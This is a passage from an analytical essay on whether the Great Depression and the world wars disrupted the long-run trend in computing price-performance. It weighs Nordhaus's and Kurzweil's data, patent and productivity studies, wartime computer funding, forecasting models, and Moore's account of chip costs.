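Nordhaus also began from Moravec's data. He found the data poorly documented and inaccurate in places, so he set about checking them against original sources. This is a reason to prefer his series, but his prewar estimate changed between versions. AI Impacts reports that his 2001 draft showed negative growth before the 1940s. In the 2002 version, the cost of computing rises by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1850 and 1940, and in the 2007 paper it falls by 0.6 per cent a year. Neither of the last two rates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

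In 2007 Nordhaus still described his estimates for the years before 1945 as "subject to large errors". Estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. Some of the prices are nearly as unreliable. According to the notes to the 2002 version, the price of Konrad Zuse's first computer, the Z1, is the cost of rebuilding it, in 1989 German marks. The price of his Z3 leaves out labour, because Zuse built it himself. EDSAC, the Cambridge computer of 1949, cost somewhere between £2,500 and a million dollars, and Nordhaus used Moravec's figure of $100,000.

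Errors of this size could change the estimated prewar rate considerably. If the best machine of 1900 was three times worse than he thought, and the best of 1939 was three times better, the fivefold gain becomes 45-fold, a doubling about every seven years. To reach Kurzweil's 8,000-fold gain, both figures would have to be wrong by a factor of about 40, in opposite directions.

A slow prewar trend would also make the effect of the Depression hard to see. If computing power was growing by 2.4 per cent a year, the Depression could have stopped progress for three years and left it only about 7 per cent below trend. Neither man's data could show a gap that small, because the score of a single machine may be wrong by a factor of three. The break in the mid-1940s is large enough to show despite errors of that size, and it was a shift to faster growth at about the time of a world war.

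## What did the Depression and the wars do to computing?

Nordhaus's best estimate for the start of rapid improvement is 1944, when the American and British governments were paying for the first electronic computers. No one funded computing this way during the First World War or the early 1930s. Those shocks affected makers of calculators and tabulators by changing how many machines customers ordered, and some makers fared far better than others.

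### The First World War

Before 1914, European firms made many of the world's calculators, but the First World War and its aftermath broke up much of that trade. The Paris workshop that made the Thomas arithmometer, an early nineteenth-century design, stopped production around 1915. The Odhner calculator, Nordhaus's best-value machine of 1900, came from a factory in St Petersburg. After the revolution of 1917, the Odhner family left Russia and restarted production in Gothenburg, Sweden.

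American makers were far from the fighting and gained customers in Washington's war agencies, which used punched cards for their statistics. The Computing-Tabulating-Recording Company, which later became IBM, roughly doubled its revenue in the four years after 1914, to about $9 million. Consumer prices rose by about half over the same years, so the real gain was much smaller.

The artillery needed calculation too. Gunners rely on firing tables, which give the elevation for each range and set of conditions, and every new gun or shell requires a new table. In 1918 the US Army recruited mathematicians and assistants to work out the tables with desk calculators and slide rules, rather than commissioning a new kind of machine.

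None of this changed the best value available in computing, which stayed flat from 1907 to 1942 in Nordhaus's 2002 figures. The flat period began seven years before the First World War, so the figures are not evidence that the war delayed or advanced computing.

### The office-machine trade in the Depression

After 1929, businesses put off buying equipment. Sales fell by more than half at National Cash Register, which sold its machines outright. IBM's revenue fell only from about $20 million in 1931 to about $17 million in 1933, and consumer prices fell by about the same proportion, so its real revenue hardly fell.

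IBM's business model explains much of the difference. It rented out its tabulators and sold the cards they used. A shop could make an old cash register last another five years, but an insurance company that had built its accounts around punched cards could not return the machines without rebuilding the accounts.

Thomas Watson, who ran IBM, also took a large risk. He kept the factories working through the slump and stored the machines and parts he could not place with customers. In 1932 he committed about $1 million to a research laboratory at Endicott, New York. If demand had stayed low for several more years, the cost of the unsold stock might have ruined the company.

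The Social Security Act of 1935 rescued IBM's gamble. It required the federal government to record the wages of some 26 million workers, and IBM had machines ready to deliver. The records office in Baltimore started with more than 400 punched-card machines and handled about half a million cards a day. For this work, IBM designed a new machine called a collator, which merged two decks of cards. IBM's revenue rose from about $19 million in 1934 to about $31 million in 1937.

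IBM also improved its products during the slump. It introduced a punch that could multiply in 1931 and an accounting machine that could print letters as well as numbers in 1934. Kurzweil's list includes neither, though both were commercial machines of the type he used for the years before 1929.

Other laboratories did worse. Bell Telephone Laboratories cut its staff, shortened the working week, and did not resume much hiring until about 1936. George Stibitz, a mathematician there, began building a calculator from telephone relays in 1937. The finished machine, which Kurzweil lists as the Bell Calculator Model 1, cost about $20,000. Managers thought it was too expensive to repeat, and Bell built no successor until wartime agencies wanted one.

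The Depression also made human calculation cheap for the Works Progress Administration, a federal agency that gave jobs to the unemployed. In 1938 it set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, which eventually employed about 450 people, most of whom did arithmetic with pencil and paper. Machines became more attractive to private offices, by contrast, because rising real wages made the clerks they kept more expensive.

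### Productivity in the 1930s

IBM's experience has a parallel in the wider economy. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, the economic historian Alexander Field (2003) argued that technology progressed faster from 1929 to 1941 than in any comparable period in American history. If he is right, a defender of Kurzweil need not explain why computing was an exception during the Depression, because technology in general kept advancing.

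Field relied on multifactor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain:

productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

If output grows by 4 per cent, hours worked by 1 per cent and capital by 2 per cent, and labour's share of income is 70 per cent, productivity growth is 4 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 2.7 per cent. Economists take a sustained rise in productivity as a sign of better technology and organisation. Field calculated the table's annual rates for the American private economy outside farming from the work of the economists John Kendrick and Robert Solow.

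| Period | Kendrick's data (per cent a year) | Solow's data (per cent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 2.02 | 0.78 |
| 1929–41 | 2.31 | 2.36 |
| 1941–48 | 1.29 | 0.89 |

The choice of 1941 as the end point matters a great deal. Kendrick had compared 1929 with 1937 and found growth of 1.6 per cent a year, down from 2 per cent in the 1920s. Field objected that unemployment was still 14.3 per cent in 1937, compared with 3.2 per cent in 1929. Productivity usually looks poor in a slack economy, so he wanted two years at similar points in the business cycle. Unemployment in 1941 was 9.9 per cent, which is closer to the 1929 level but still far above it.

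Together, Kendrick's two rates imply that productivity grew by about 3.6 per cent a year between 1937 and 1941. The case for the 1930s therefore depends heavily on those four years, when the economy was recovering and rearmament had begun. Field argued that rearmament could not have taught industry much, because only 2.5 per cent of the military spending of 1941 to 1945 had taken place by the end of 1941. Recovery probably accounts for some of the gain, but his comparison does not show how much.

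His evidence on research depends less on the choice of dates. American companies founded an average of 66 research laboratories a year between 1919 and 1928, and 73 a year between 1929 and 1936. Manufacturers employed 10,918 research staff in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Growth in research employment slowed during the war.

Field also concluded that the war held civilian industry back by taking away skilled workers, managers and investment. Output per hour outside the munitions industries fell in 1942 and 1943. The War Production Board, which allocated materials, restricted civilian production of typewriters and other office machines, and IBM turned much of its factory space over to weapons. An ordinary firm that wanted a new calculator was worse off in 1943 than in 1939, even though the Army was paying for ENIAC.

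### Who invented after the banks failed

Averages for the whole economy can hide a change in who was able to invent. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) divides 1.4 million American patents filed between 1910 and 1949 into company patents and independent patents, which belonged to the inventor or another individual. Independent patents fell from about 227,000 in the 1920s to 133,000 in the 1930s, while company patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000.

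Those totals alone cannot show that the Depression was responsible, since research was already moving into large firms. Babina and colleagues therefore compared counties in which at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with counties in which none did. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more patenting changed in the first group than in the second. In simplified form, the equation is

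ln(patents) = county effect + state-and-decade effect + β × (bank suspension × after 1929)

The county effect controls for permanent differences between counties, and the state-and-decade effect controls for anything that affected a whole state in a given decade. β is the extra change in the distressed counties after these controls.

Independent patenting fell by 13 per cent more in the distressed counties than elsewhere. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar paths before 1930, which makes an older cause less likely. The gap lasted 70 years and was widest among young inventors and those without an earlier patent. Independent inventors seldom borrowed from banks, but they depended on wealthy local backers whom the same crisis had hurt. Counties with higher unemployment or a deeper fall in retail sales showed no comparable drop, so Babina and colleagues think lost access to finance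 caused most of the decline.

Large companies in the distressed counties filed 6.4 per cent more patents than those elsewhere, relative to earlier decades, while new companies filed 3.4 per cent fewer. Much of the large companies' gain came from young and inexperienced inventors, the group whose independent patenting fell most. Independent patents from the distressed counties received about as many later citations in total as before, because most of the missing patents would have been cited little. In Cook County, which contains Chicago, independent patents fell by 47 per cent in the 1930s and company patents by 9 per cent, yet total citations to the county's patents rose by 34 per cent.

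Big companies hired people who could no longer invent on their own, which Babina and colleagues suggest reconciles the damage of the Depression with Field's decade of progress. Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that bank distress reduced the quantity and quality of invention even at companies with research laboratories, especially in capital-intensive industries. But enough of those companies were in healthier counties or less capital-intensive industries to soften the effect on the national total.

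Comparing counties can show where the crisis hurt more, but not how much it hurt the country as a whole, since every county went through the Depression. Patents also don't measure the price of computing. But the findings fit what happened in office machinery, where IBM could pay for a laboratory in the worst years. Charts would not show what an unfunded inventor in a distressed county might have built in 1933.

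### The wartime machines and who paid for them

Several people set out to build automatic calculators before any army showed an interest. Konrad Zuse, an engineer in Berlin, started in the mid-1930s in his parents' flat. Stibitz at Bell, Howard Aiken at Harvard and John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, were working on designs by the end of the decade. The table shows who paid for the main machines of the next few years.

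| Machine | Who paid | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Calculator Model 1, 1940 | Bell Telephone Laboratories | Designing telephone circuits | About $20,000 |
| Zuse's Z3, 1941 | Zuse, his supporters and a German aviation institute | Aircraft calculations | Materials only; Zuse gave his labour |
| Atanasoff-Berry Computer, 1942 | Iowa State College and a private foundation | Solving sets of linear equations | About $6,000 in grants |
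| Colossus, 1943 | British government | Breaking German ciphers | No reliable figure |
| Harvard Mark I, 1944 | IBM; the US Navy ran it | Scientific tables, then war work | From about $200,000 to $442,686, depending on the account |
| ENIAC, 1946 | US Army | Firing tables | About $487,000 |

The Army commissioned ENIAC because it was short of firing tables, as it had been in 1918. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out one shell's path, and a table required thousands of paths. In 1943 the Army's Ordnance Department gave the University of Pennsylvania a contract for an electronic machine that could calculate each path in about 30 seconds. The original estimate was $150,000, and the final cost was more than three times that. The machine was not ready until after Japan surrendered, and its first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

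It is hard to see who else would have paid. Bell had been unwilling to build another $20,000 machine, and Aiken's first choice of partner, the Monroe calculator company, had turned him down before IBM accepted. The Army could justify an uncertain project costing nearly half a million dollars because it needed the tables urgently and did not have to sell the result.

Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office's research station, designed Colossus to help codebreakers read the German high command's teleprinter messages. Many of his colleagues doubted that a machine with some 1,500 vacuum tubes could run reliably. He went ahead with the Post Office's support and some of his own money. The first machine was working by the end of 1943, and nine more followed.

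After the war, the authorities had most of the machines dismantled and ordered Flowers to destroy his records to keep the work secret. He reportedly asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar computer, but the bank refused because it did not believe such a machine could work. He was not allowed to reply that he had already built several. The mathematician Max Newman, who had directed the work at Bletchley Park, took some of the knowledge to the University of Manchester, where he started a computer project.

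Germany gave Zuse's work low priority. The army called him up in 1939, then released him to work for an aircraft company. His friend Helmut Schreyer proposed an electronic computer with about 2,000 tubes, but officials turned it down because they expected the war to end before he could finish. An aviation institute helped pay for the Z3, a relay machine that Zuse completed in 1941. Allied bombs destroyed it in Berlin, probably in December 1943. Zuse moved its successor, the Z4, to the Bavarian Alps in 1945, and it had no regular customer until a Swiss university rented it in 1950.

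The war also ended a promising project in the United States. Atanasoff left Iowa for a naval laboratory in 1942, before his electronic computer was fully reliable, and he never resumed work on it. The college did not complete a patent application and later took the machine apart. A few thousand dollars of civilian money had paid for this computer, which ended the long standstill in Nordhaus's 2002 figures.

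In *Reckoners*, a history of the first computers, Paul Ceruzzi thinks that the parts needed for a computer had existed for some time and that demand from business, government and science had built up by the late 1930s. He calls the Second World War "the catalyst that brought those demands together" and, at least in America, the source of the money. He thinks computers would have come without the war but would have looked different. The pioneers of the 1930s imagined a few machines in universities and government and some modest ones for industry.

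### Wartime contracts and their effects

Most wartime research money went to technologies other than computing, though computer designers later used some of them. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), created in 1941 from a committee set up the year before, placed more than 2,200 research contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traces the resulting patents. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

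Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each pairing one county with one field of technology, and measured how much of each cluster's patenting in the 1940s came from OSRD contracts. Heavily funded and unfunded clusters had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, dropped back soon afterwards, then climbed to ten times the prewar level by 1960.

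New firms appeared in the funded places and others moved there. The later growth did not come mainly from the wartime contractors or direct follow-ups to their inventions, and it did not depend on continued federal research money. This suggests that temporary funding had started growth that sustained itself. Firms that moved in may have left other counties poorer, so the local gains could overstate the national gain. Gross and Sampat therefore compared the United States with other countries, and found that American patenting pulled sharply ahead after the war in the fields the OSRD had funded. American invention as a whole shifted towards electronics and communications.

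ENIAC was an Army project, not an OSRD one, but radar research contributed directly to the next computers. Radar engineers had learned to store a train of pulses in a tube of mercury, and the designers of EDSAC and BINAC, both on Kurzweil's list, used such tubes as memory. Radar receivers also needed purer germanium and silicon, the materials from which Bell's researchers made the first transistors. This seems at odds with Field's doubts about the war's benefits, though he was describing productivity across the economy up to 1948 and listed radar among the exceptions.

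War orders also lowered the cost of making things. Economists have long known that unit costs fall as a factory's total past output rises, but lower costs also raise sales, so it is hard to tell which causes which. Output and time also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to separate experience from general progress. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the Second World War as a natural experiment, an event that changes one cause for reasons unrelated to the effect. Battlefield needs set the demand for weapons, and production rose, levelled off and fell while the calendar moved steadily on. In simplified form, their model is

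log(cost) = constant + α × time + β × log(total output so far)

For ships, aircraft and vehicles, each doubling of total output cut the labour needed per unit by an estimated 14 per cent (β ≈ −0.22). Labour per unit also fell by about 2 per cent a month regardless of output. For a wider set of more than 500 military products, doubling total output cut unit cost by only about 4 per cent. The decline that was independent of output accounted for a third of the fall in cost for the ships, aircraft and vehicles, and 60 per cent for the wider set.

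Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and the passage of time mattered about equally. They had no monthly figures for research on each product, so war-funded research may have contributed to both. The effect of experience also varied widely between products, and none of the three datasets isolates computers. If computing behaved like the average weapon, its cost would depend partly on how much customers ordered, contrary to Jurvetson's claim that there is no coupling to the economy.

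### Shocks that feed computing and shocks that starve it

A war or a depression can help computing by bringing more money, people and orders to those who build the machines, or hurt it by taking them away. The Second World War gave American computing support on a scale that no peacetime customer had approached. It is no surprise that computing advanced during the war, and this is little evidence of what would happen if governments and companies withdrew their support.

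The Depression comes closer to a test, because private money did dry up for several years. Independent inventors, cash register makers and the staff of Bell Laboratories all suffered. IBM benefited, first because Watson was willing to carry unsold stock and then because a federal law created the largest record-keeping job in the country. The Depression is therefore poor evidence that policy cannot affect computing, since policy rescued the industry's most important manufacturer.

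Computing projects lacked resources only in some places. Bombing destroyed Zuse's machine, and Germany's defeat left him without a market. Secrecy denied Flowers a market for his, and Atanasoff's project ended when he left for war work. Each line of work stopped or fell years behind. The state of the art kept advancing because people elsewhere had money, usually from the American military.

Kurzweil's defenders can accept all this and still have a strong reply. One shock closed factories, another cut off credit, and a third brought in public money, yet computing was still on a long exponential climb after all of them. If the trend had depended closely on outside support, its history should have been far more uneven. Moreover, at least four groups in two countries began work on automatic calculators in the 1930s without military money, so stopping one would have left the others at work. This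 suggests that demand and the available parts were leading people towards the same invention.

The history supports part of this. Independent starts in Berlin, New York, Massachusetts and Iowa are good evidence for the weaker sense of inevitability, that somebody would have built a computer within a decade or two. But they are poor evidence about the date or the pace, because three of the four designs were slow relay or electromechanical machines and the electronic one was abandoned. The history is also less smooth than the reply implies, with an abrupt break in the mid-1940s.

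Opposite shocks could have tested the trend properly only if support for computing had ended after 1945 as abruptly as it had begun. Instead, the Cold War began almost at once, and the American armed forces kept paying for computers as large and fast as engineers could make them. Ceruzzi notes that as late as 1950 the military controlled every large computer in the United States except IBM's SSEC.

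## Would the chart show an interruption?

If the Depression or a war had stopped progress in computing for several years, Kurzweil's chart would probably look much as it does now. A logarithmic scale compresses setbacks along with growth, and the chart has only a handful of points before 1939.

### A five-year halt, drawn to scale

Kurzweil's figure for 1910 to 1950 is a doubling every three years. If all progress had stopped for five years during that period, computing would have fallen behind the trend by a factor of 2^(5/3), or about 3.2. A buyer at the end of the halt would have gotten less than a third of the computing that the trend implied. On a logarithmic chart, the gap would be log₁₀ 3.2, or about half a power of ten.

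On a chart that covers 19 powers of ten, that is 2.6 per cent of the height, or 4 millimetres if the chart is printed 15 centimetres tall. The drop would take up a smaller share of a chart that covered more powers of ten. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a version titled *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*. A line that followed his 2001 formula from 1900 to 2100 would climb 63 powers of ten, and the same halt would take up less than 1 per cent of that height.

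A slowdown is at least as easy to miss. Ten years at half speed leaves computing power below the trend by a factor of 3.2, the same as the five-year halt. If the doubling time had lengthened from three years to four for all of the 1930s, computing power would have ended the decade below the trend by a factor of 1.8.

Fitting a line through the points also hides part of the loss, because a least-squares line would pass between the machines just before the halt and those just after it. If the points were evenly spaced and the halt fell in the middle, no machine would be more than a factor of about 1.8 from the line.

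Errors in the early data are as large as the halt. Nordhaus's figures for early machines are uncertain by a factor of three, which equals nearly five years of growth at Kurzweil's rate. Finding a halt also requires comparing a machine from before it with one from after it. If one score is three times too high and the other three times too low, the comparison is off by a factor of nine, enough to hide a halt of more than nine years or make one appear where none occurred.

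Kurzweil's defenders can reply that the mark's small size supports their case, because losing a factor of 3.2 hardly matters beside a trillionfold gain. That is a good defence of the claim that growth survived the century's disasters, but it does not show that the disasters had no effect. A five-year delay also matters to anyone who wants to know when a particular machine will arrive.

Closely spaced data have revealed pauses in a trend that people usually draw as a straight line. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) used data from Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel to track the chip with the most transistors per square millimetre in each year from 1959 to 2013. Two straight segments on a logarithmic plot, with doubling times of 17 and 33 months, fitted the data roughly. A model with six waves fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.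 In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely grew for at least three.

The search procedure favoured plateaus, so it may have found more of them than another method would. Density is also only one part of price-performance, which can improve through better design while density stands still. But a search for three-year pauses was possible only because the data included a chip for nearly every year.

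### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Two statistical models describe what happens after a shock. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of price-performance, so that y rises by 1 with each doubling, and let μ be its average rise per year. In a trend-stationary series,

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ,

where eₜ is the disturbance in year t. The line y₀ + μt never moves. Each year's value depends on that line and the current disturbance, so a bad year has no effect on later ones.

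In a random walk with drift,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where nₜ is the shock in year t. Growth starts from wherever the series was the year before. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

yₜ = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ),

so every past shock remains in the total.

With a three-year doubling time, μ is 1/3. In the random walk, a five-year pause means five shocks of −1/3, each cancelling one year's growth, for a permanent loss of 5/3 doublings, or a factor of 3.2. In the trend-stationary series, the disturbance falls from −1/3 to −5/3 over the five years and returns to zero when the pause ends. The table shows price-performance in both cases, starting from 1.

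| Years since the pause began | No pause | Random walk with drift | Trend-stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 15 | 32 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 102 | 32 | 102 |

After the pause, the random walk grows as fast as before but reaches every later level five years late. The trend-stationary series reaches later levels on time, but only by jumping fourfold in one year. A more realistic version would close the gap over several years but would still need unusually fast growth.

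Such a catch-up is possible if engineers keep working through a slump and their companies release the results when customers return. It is much less likely if the laboratories have closed. Kurzweil says the economy "snaps back" after a recession, meaning that the effects of a shock fade. If he believes the same of computing, he needs evidence of unusually fast progress just after each shock, and a chart with one machine from the 1930s cannot provide it.

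Shocks in a random walk can also cancel out. If the Depression had set computing back five years and wartime spending had then moved it forward five, the machines of the late 1940s would fall exactly on the old trend line, and a reader of the chart would conclude that neither event had mattered. This is plausible, given how much the American and British governments spent on electronic machines after 1940.

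Both equations keep μ constant, so they allow for a change in level but not in growth rate. Neither could produce the sharp acceleration that Nordhaus dated to about 1944 unless μ changed.

### Testing the models on past prices

Researchers have tested such models by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. Each had 10 to 39 years of annual data on unit cost and production.

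They compared six formulas. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, Theodore Wright's 1936 formula for the effect of experience on the cost of aeroplanes:

Moore: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B × (total output)^(−w)

Nagy and colleagues pointed out that Moore's law makes progress "inexorable", because cost depends on the date, not on anything people can control. Kurzweil used the same word in 2009.

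They fitted each formula as a fixed line through all the data before the forecast date, which treats shocks as temporary. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. From 37,745 errors they found that the square root of the error, measured in powers of ten, rose steadily with the number of years ahead:

√error ≈ 0.17 + 0.025 × years ahead

Squaring this gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. The typical twenty-year forecast error for an ordinary technology is therefore almost as large as the shortfall from the five-year halt.

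Farmer and Lafond, two of the three researchers who studied wartime weapons costs, tested the random walk in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by more than chance would explain. They used only six years of prices at a time to estimate a technology's average rate of change and its volatility, K, the typical size of its yearly shocks. They then forecast up to twenty years ahead from the last of those prices, making 6,391 forecasts in all.

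For a random walk, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to make the forecast. The term τ comes from new shocks piling up. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, and more data reduce it. With m = 5, the typical error twenty years ahead is about nine times as large as the error one year ahead.

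The errors grew with the horizon as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond matched the larger errors by assuming that part of each shock carried over, so that a bad year brought a further loss 63 per cent as large the year after. Some of this carry-over may come from averaging prices over a year, which can make unrelated shocks look connected.

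On average, the random walk model predicted costs better than a fixed line did, especially a few years ahead. When a cost had strayed from its old line, the latest price was a better guide than the line. This is evidence that shocks to a technology tend to last. The evidence is weaker for any single technology, because most of the series were too short for the standard test that separates the two models. Farmer and Lafond also could not establish that their model was correctly specified.

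They also found that sudden changes of trend occur, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. This supports the part of Kurzweil's view that concerns steady averages. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, however, progress tended to be slightly slower than they had predicted.

### What the tests can show about computing

The 53 technologies include transistors, memory chips (DRAM) and hard disks, so the results can be used to test directly whether a halt would show in modern data. The table compares the progress lost in a five-year halt with the drift that ordinary yearly shocks would cause over the same time. The drift is K × √5, calculated from Farmer and Lafond's estimates.

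| Component | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Loss from a five-year halt | Typical drift over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39 per cent | 12-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Memory chips | 37 | 36 per cent | 9-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44 per cent | 18-fold | 2.0-fold |

A five-year halt in any of these series would be easy to see. Even a product that improved at the prewar rate Kurzweil assumed, with the volatility that Farmer and Lafond found typical of that rate, would fall short of its trend by more than two and a half times its usual deviation. Yearly prices for one kind of product can therefore show an interruption that would not be visible in a chart of scattered record-holders.

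None of this is evidence about the 1930s, because the longest computing series in either dataset covers less than forty years and neither dataset includes calculators or tabulators. Farmer and Lafond noted that computing has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggested that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of fifty years or less. Kurzweil's chart covers about a century.

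Both datasets also have survivorship bias. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the study cannot show how often a promising technology stops improving.

The data have another gap that matters more for the Depression. Nagy and colleagues found that production of nearly every technology grew exponentially, as Devendra Sahal had suggested earlier. If total output grows as e^(gt), Moore's law can be rewritten as Wright's law with w = m/g. The two laws then make the same forecasts, although only Wright's law makes progress depend on orders. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested both laws and found that their errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction.

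The laws would diverge in a slump, but Nagy and colleagues had almost no cases of falling production. Nordhaus's production figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. He estimated that manufacturers had built about 8,200 calculating devices by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, so cumulative output was doubling about every three years. Suppose price-performance had doubled at the same pace, which makes w about 1, and annual output then fell by half and stayed there for five years.

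Under Moore's law, price-performance would still improve 3.2-fold over the five years. Under Wright's law it would improve only about 1.6-fold, because total output would grow by about 60 per cent instead of tripling. The Depression could thus have halved the five-year improvement even if no laboratory had closed. The postwar data cannot rule this out, because the two laws look equivalent in them.

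### Prices that could reveal a prewar slowdown

Detecting a slowdown would take many dated prices for comparable commercial machines, from the 1920s to the early 1940s. Suppose a researcher has n prices spread evenly across the years before and after a halt. If their scores scatter around the trend by a typical amount σ, in powers of ten, the standard error of the estimated loss is about

4σ/√n.

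It would be half as large if the growth rate were already known, but the same prices have to supply that too.

A loss should be at least twice its standard error to stand out. If scores scatter by a factor of three, detecting the 3.2-fold loss would take about 58 prices. Even if Nordhaus's 12 reliable older technologies were spread evenly around the slump, they would be enough to detect only a halt of about eleven years or longer.

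Consistent prices would help more than additional ones. If a researcher compared machines of one type, timed on the same task, the scatter might fall to about 25 per cent, and a handful of prices would be enough to detect the loss at Kurzweil's rate of growth. At the much slower prewar rate that Nordhaus found for computing power, the loss would be only about 13 per cent, and detecting it would take some 220 consistent prices, or more than 5,000 rough ones. These are minimum figures, because they assume that the errors in the prices are independent, whereas the shocks in a random walk accumulate.

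The chart would have to use the prices that customers paid, which for tabulators means the monthly rent. American consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so a calculator whose list price never changed became about a third more expensive in real terms. A researcher using list prices would record this as a setback, even if dealers were giving large discounts or generous trade-ins.

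Yearly catalogues and rental schedules would be the best evidence, since they could show when a loss began. Nordhaus's trade sources date from 1924 and 1940, before and after the slump, so comparing them might reveal a loss but not whether it began in 1926 or 1932.

Distinguishing a lasting loss from a temporary one would also require prices from the recovery, to show whether the industry returned to its old trend line or only to its old rate of improvement. Those prices could come only from roughly 1934 to 1941, because wartime restrictions on civilian office machines cut the recovery short.

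## What has driven the trend since 1945, and has its pace held?

Records of speeds and prices are much better after 1945 than before, and several of the engineers who produced the trend have explained why they think it happened. They disagree most about what would happen if people put less money and effort into computing.

### Computers that help design computers

Kurzweil's explanation is feedback: better computers help people design the next ones. Kurzweil turned this into a small mathematical model in 2001. In it, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

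V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

Combining the equations gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

V(t) = V₀ × e^(kt), where k = C₁C₂,

and the doubling time is 0.693/k. For a three-year doubling, k is 0.23. No term stands for money, engineers or policy, so in this version nobody could slow the growth by withdrawing them.

The simple model gives a constant doubling time, whereas Kurzweil's data showed a shrinking one. He therefore added N, the amount people spend on computation, and made new knowledge depend on N × V. The growth rate of V is then k × N. If N grows exponentially at a rate g, the solution is

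V(t) = V₀ × exp[(kN₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)],

which is a double exponential, the same form as the formula he fitted to his 49 machines. (The solution printed in his essay contains a slip. Its exponent grows with the square of time, which is not a double exponential.)

In this fuller model, halving spending (N) halves growth, and if N falls to zero, price-performance stops improving. The logarithm of V rises in step with total spending to date, so a five-year halt in spending loses five years of progress, which only extra spending later can make up. Kurzweil's own equations therefore contradict the claim that growth does not depend on outside events. He conceded this in his 2003 reply to Tuomi, writing that "External factors are very much involved". He could still argue that computing is too profitable for spending to fall for long, but that is a claim about investors, and a large enough shock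 or a strict enough policy could make it false.

The model also fits the data poorly once N has a realistic value. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, the growth rate itself rises by only about 1.2 per cent a year, so the model matches the formula only if spending on computing grew by 1.2 per cent a year throughout the century. Nordhaus's count of calculating devices grew by about 27 per cent a year between the 1890s and the 1910s. If spending grew anywhere near that fast, the model would predict far more acceleration than anyone has observed. Each improvement must therefore have been harder to achieve than the last.

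### How chips became cheaper

The model also leaves out what engineers did to make computing cheaper. Moore explained this for chips in his 1965 article, and Tuomi reconstructs his reasoning in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. Processing a chip cost about the same however many components it held, so adding components spread that cost over more of them. But chips with more components failed more often in manufacturing. The cost per component was therefore lowest at an intermediate number, about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965.

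A simple formula shows how this works. Let F be the cost of processing one chip, n the number of components on it, and suppose the share of chips that work falls as e^(−n/m), where m is larger in a cleaner factory. The cost of each working component is then

F × e^(n/m) / n,

which is lowest when n = m, at about 2.7F/m. As manufacturers reduced defects, m rose, so the cheapest chip held more components and each component cost less. Moore forecast 65,000 components by 1975, and he thought the means of getting there already existed: "Only the engineering effort is needed."

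Ten years later, Moore worked out where the gains had come from. Chips had grown about 20-fold in area and components had become about 32 times denser, together accounting for a 640-fold increase. He attributed the rest, a factor of about 100, to better circuit and device design. He thought engineers had nearly used up that last source, so he lengthened his forecast doubling time to two years. Tuomi doubts the arithmetic, because Moore counted about 64,000 components in a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Even if Tuomi is right, engineers had to work for the gains, and Moore expected the pace to drop when one source ran out.

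Learning from production fits this account, since a factory that makes more chips has more chances to find the causes of defects. Fewer orders would then slow improvement, as under Wright's law.

Tuomi gives more weight to the industry's unusual economic position. Memory chips and microprocessors sold in large numbers because each design had many uses, and the programmers who applied them bore much of the design cost. He argues that technology developed largely independently of what end users needed, which is close to Jurvetson's claim that the economy did not drive the trend. But Tuomi's explanation is itself economic, and he expected the pace to change as the industry's economic conditions did.

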